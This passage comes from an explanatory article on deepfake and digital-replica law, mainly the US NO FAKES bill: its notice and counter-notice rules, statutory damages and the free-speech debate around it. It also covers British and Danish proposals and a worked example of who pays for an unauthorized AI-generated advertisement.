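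The uploader could respond with a notarized counter-notice, and the platform could then choose to restore the material. *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, describes restoration as happening within 14 days, but the bill makes 14 days the minimum wait. For an advertisement timed to a championship game, that wait would have the same effect as a permanent ban. To deter false notices, the bill would set a penalty of at least $25,000, and it would treat a sender who failed to consider in good faith whether the use was authorized as having made a false statement.

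The amounts that violators would owe the injured person vary widely:

| Violator | Minimum award |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

If the person's actual losses plus the violator's profits came to more, the violator would owe that sum instead. Courts could also issue injunctions and, for willful violations, award punitive damages. Labeling the content as AI-generated would not be a defense.

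The $25,000 per work that a company would owe under the bill is about 42 times the union's $600.60 fee for a commercial made with a replica. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, it would expect an unlicensed advertisement to cost about $2,500 on average under the bill, compared with about $60 if it risked only the missing fee. But the bill doesn't define "work," so ten thousand versions of one forbidden advertisement in an automated campaign might count as ten thousand works, for an absurd total of $250 million. Congress should define the term before passing the bill.

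### The argument over free speech

Most of the entertainment industry supports the bill. SAG-AFTRA members endorsed it in an open letter (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Bryan Lourd, who runs CAA, argued in a New York Times essay that the principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). A performer who sells limited permissions has good reason to agree, since a license is worth less if strangers can use the performer's likeness for free in ways the license doesn't allow.

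Digital rights groups oppose the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that it would create "another layer of internet censorship" instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas. The EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups asked the committee's leaders not to advance the bill, according to CMS. Senator Ted Cruz cited the AI-generated videos from Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, which showed Pratt as Batman and Luke Skywalker, as speech that deserves protection.

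Pratt can authorize a replica of his own face, so a video that used an opponent's face would be a better test than his portrayals of himself. The bill excludes satire, parody, commentary, news, and many documentary and biographical uses, unless they depict sexually explicit conduct. The RIAA, which represents record companies, cites the exclusions for news and parody in reply to critics. The sponsors also say they added the counter-notice to protect free speech, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

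These protections would work better in court than on a platform. A platform risks at least $25,000 if a moderator wrongly leaves a replica up, but usually loses nothing if the moderator wrongly removes a parody. Most people who post jokes won't visit a notary to get one restored. The critics are probably right that lawful speech would disappear, though nobody can say how much. Licensed advertisements would also be at risk, but Congress could reduce that risk by letting platforms restore a video immediately when the uploader shows a signed license that covers it.

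The bill would also override less state law than its supporters suggest in their summaries. It would override state-law claims over replicas in an "expressive work," but not claims under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. Holland & Knight (2026) gives Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive. If an ordinary potato-chip advertisement isn't an expressive work, states could keep passing new rules for replicas in advertising.

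After the committee vote, Blackburn tried to move the bill through the full Senate, but Cruz alone blocked it on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It still wasn't law in early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it a fifth time.

### Britain and Denmark

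British performers want a similar right. On November 30, 2026, Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* reported that Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen had also signed an open letter from Equity calling for "personality rights" against unauthorized deepfakes. The signatories accuse big technology companies of "helping themselves to intellectual property," according to TechRadar's *Hollywood actors demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*.

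British law leaves gaps, as CMS explains. Performers' rights protect recordings of a performance, so they may not cover a new performance in a copied voice. The law of passing off, which stops traders from misrepresenting their goods as someone else's, can help a star with a commercial reputation but rarely helps a little-known actor. In March 2026 the government proposed to explore a new right over replicas or personality, but it hasn't committed to one.

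Denmark's government went further in 2025 and drafted a copyright amendment. It would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The protection would last until 50 years after death. Like the American bill, the draft covers ordinary people and doesn't require a contract with whoever shared the imitation. Equity's proposed contract with Pact would bind producers but not a viewer who reposts a clip.

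### Who pays for the sneer

Suppose the actor had signed the snack license after the NO FAKES bill took effect, and a court treated the tone limit as part of the license's scope.

| | Under the contracts | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Snack company | Owes damages, although it was honest | Owes nothing if it removes the video promptly once it knows |
| Developer | Owes what its own contracts promise | Probably owes nothing |
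| Platform | Owes nothing | Must remove the video after a valid notice |
| Viewer | Owes nothing | Owes nothing if they delete the copy promptly once they know |

The actor could use the bill to get the video taken down, but probably not to recover the $20,000, because nobody knew about the breach when the charity canceled. To recover the money, the actor has to rely on the company's promise and show that the loss was foreseeable. The company can then turn to the developer, which should pay because it disabled a check its customer relied on. If the check had been running and had missed the sneer, the case for making the developer pay would be weaker, and the company's failure to listen would matter more.

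The viewer should only have to delete the copy, because they had no access to the license and no reason to think that an advertisement on the company's own page was unauthorized. If the actor explains this and the viewer refuses to delete it, the bill would allow a claim for at least $5,000, but the viewer could reply that the repost was commentary on a strangely hostile advertisement. That defense might well succeed if the caption made fun of the company. It would be much weaker if the viewer had extracted the actor's voice and used it to sell something else.
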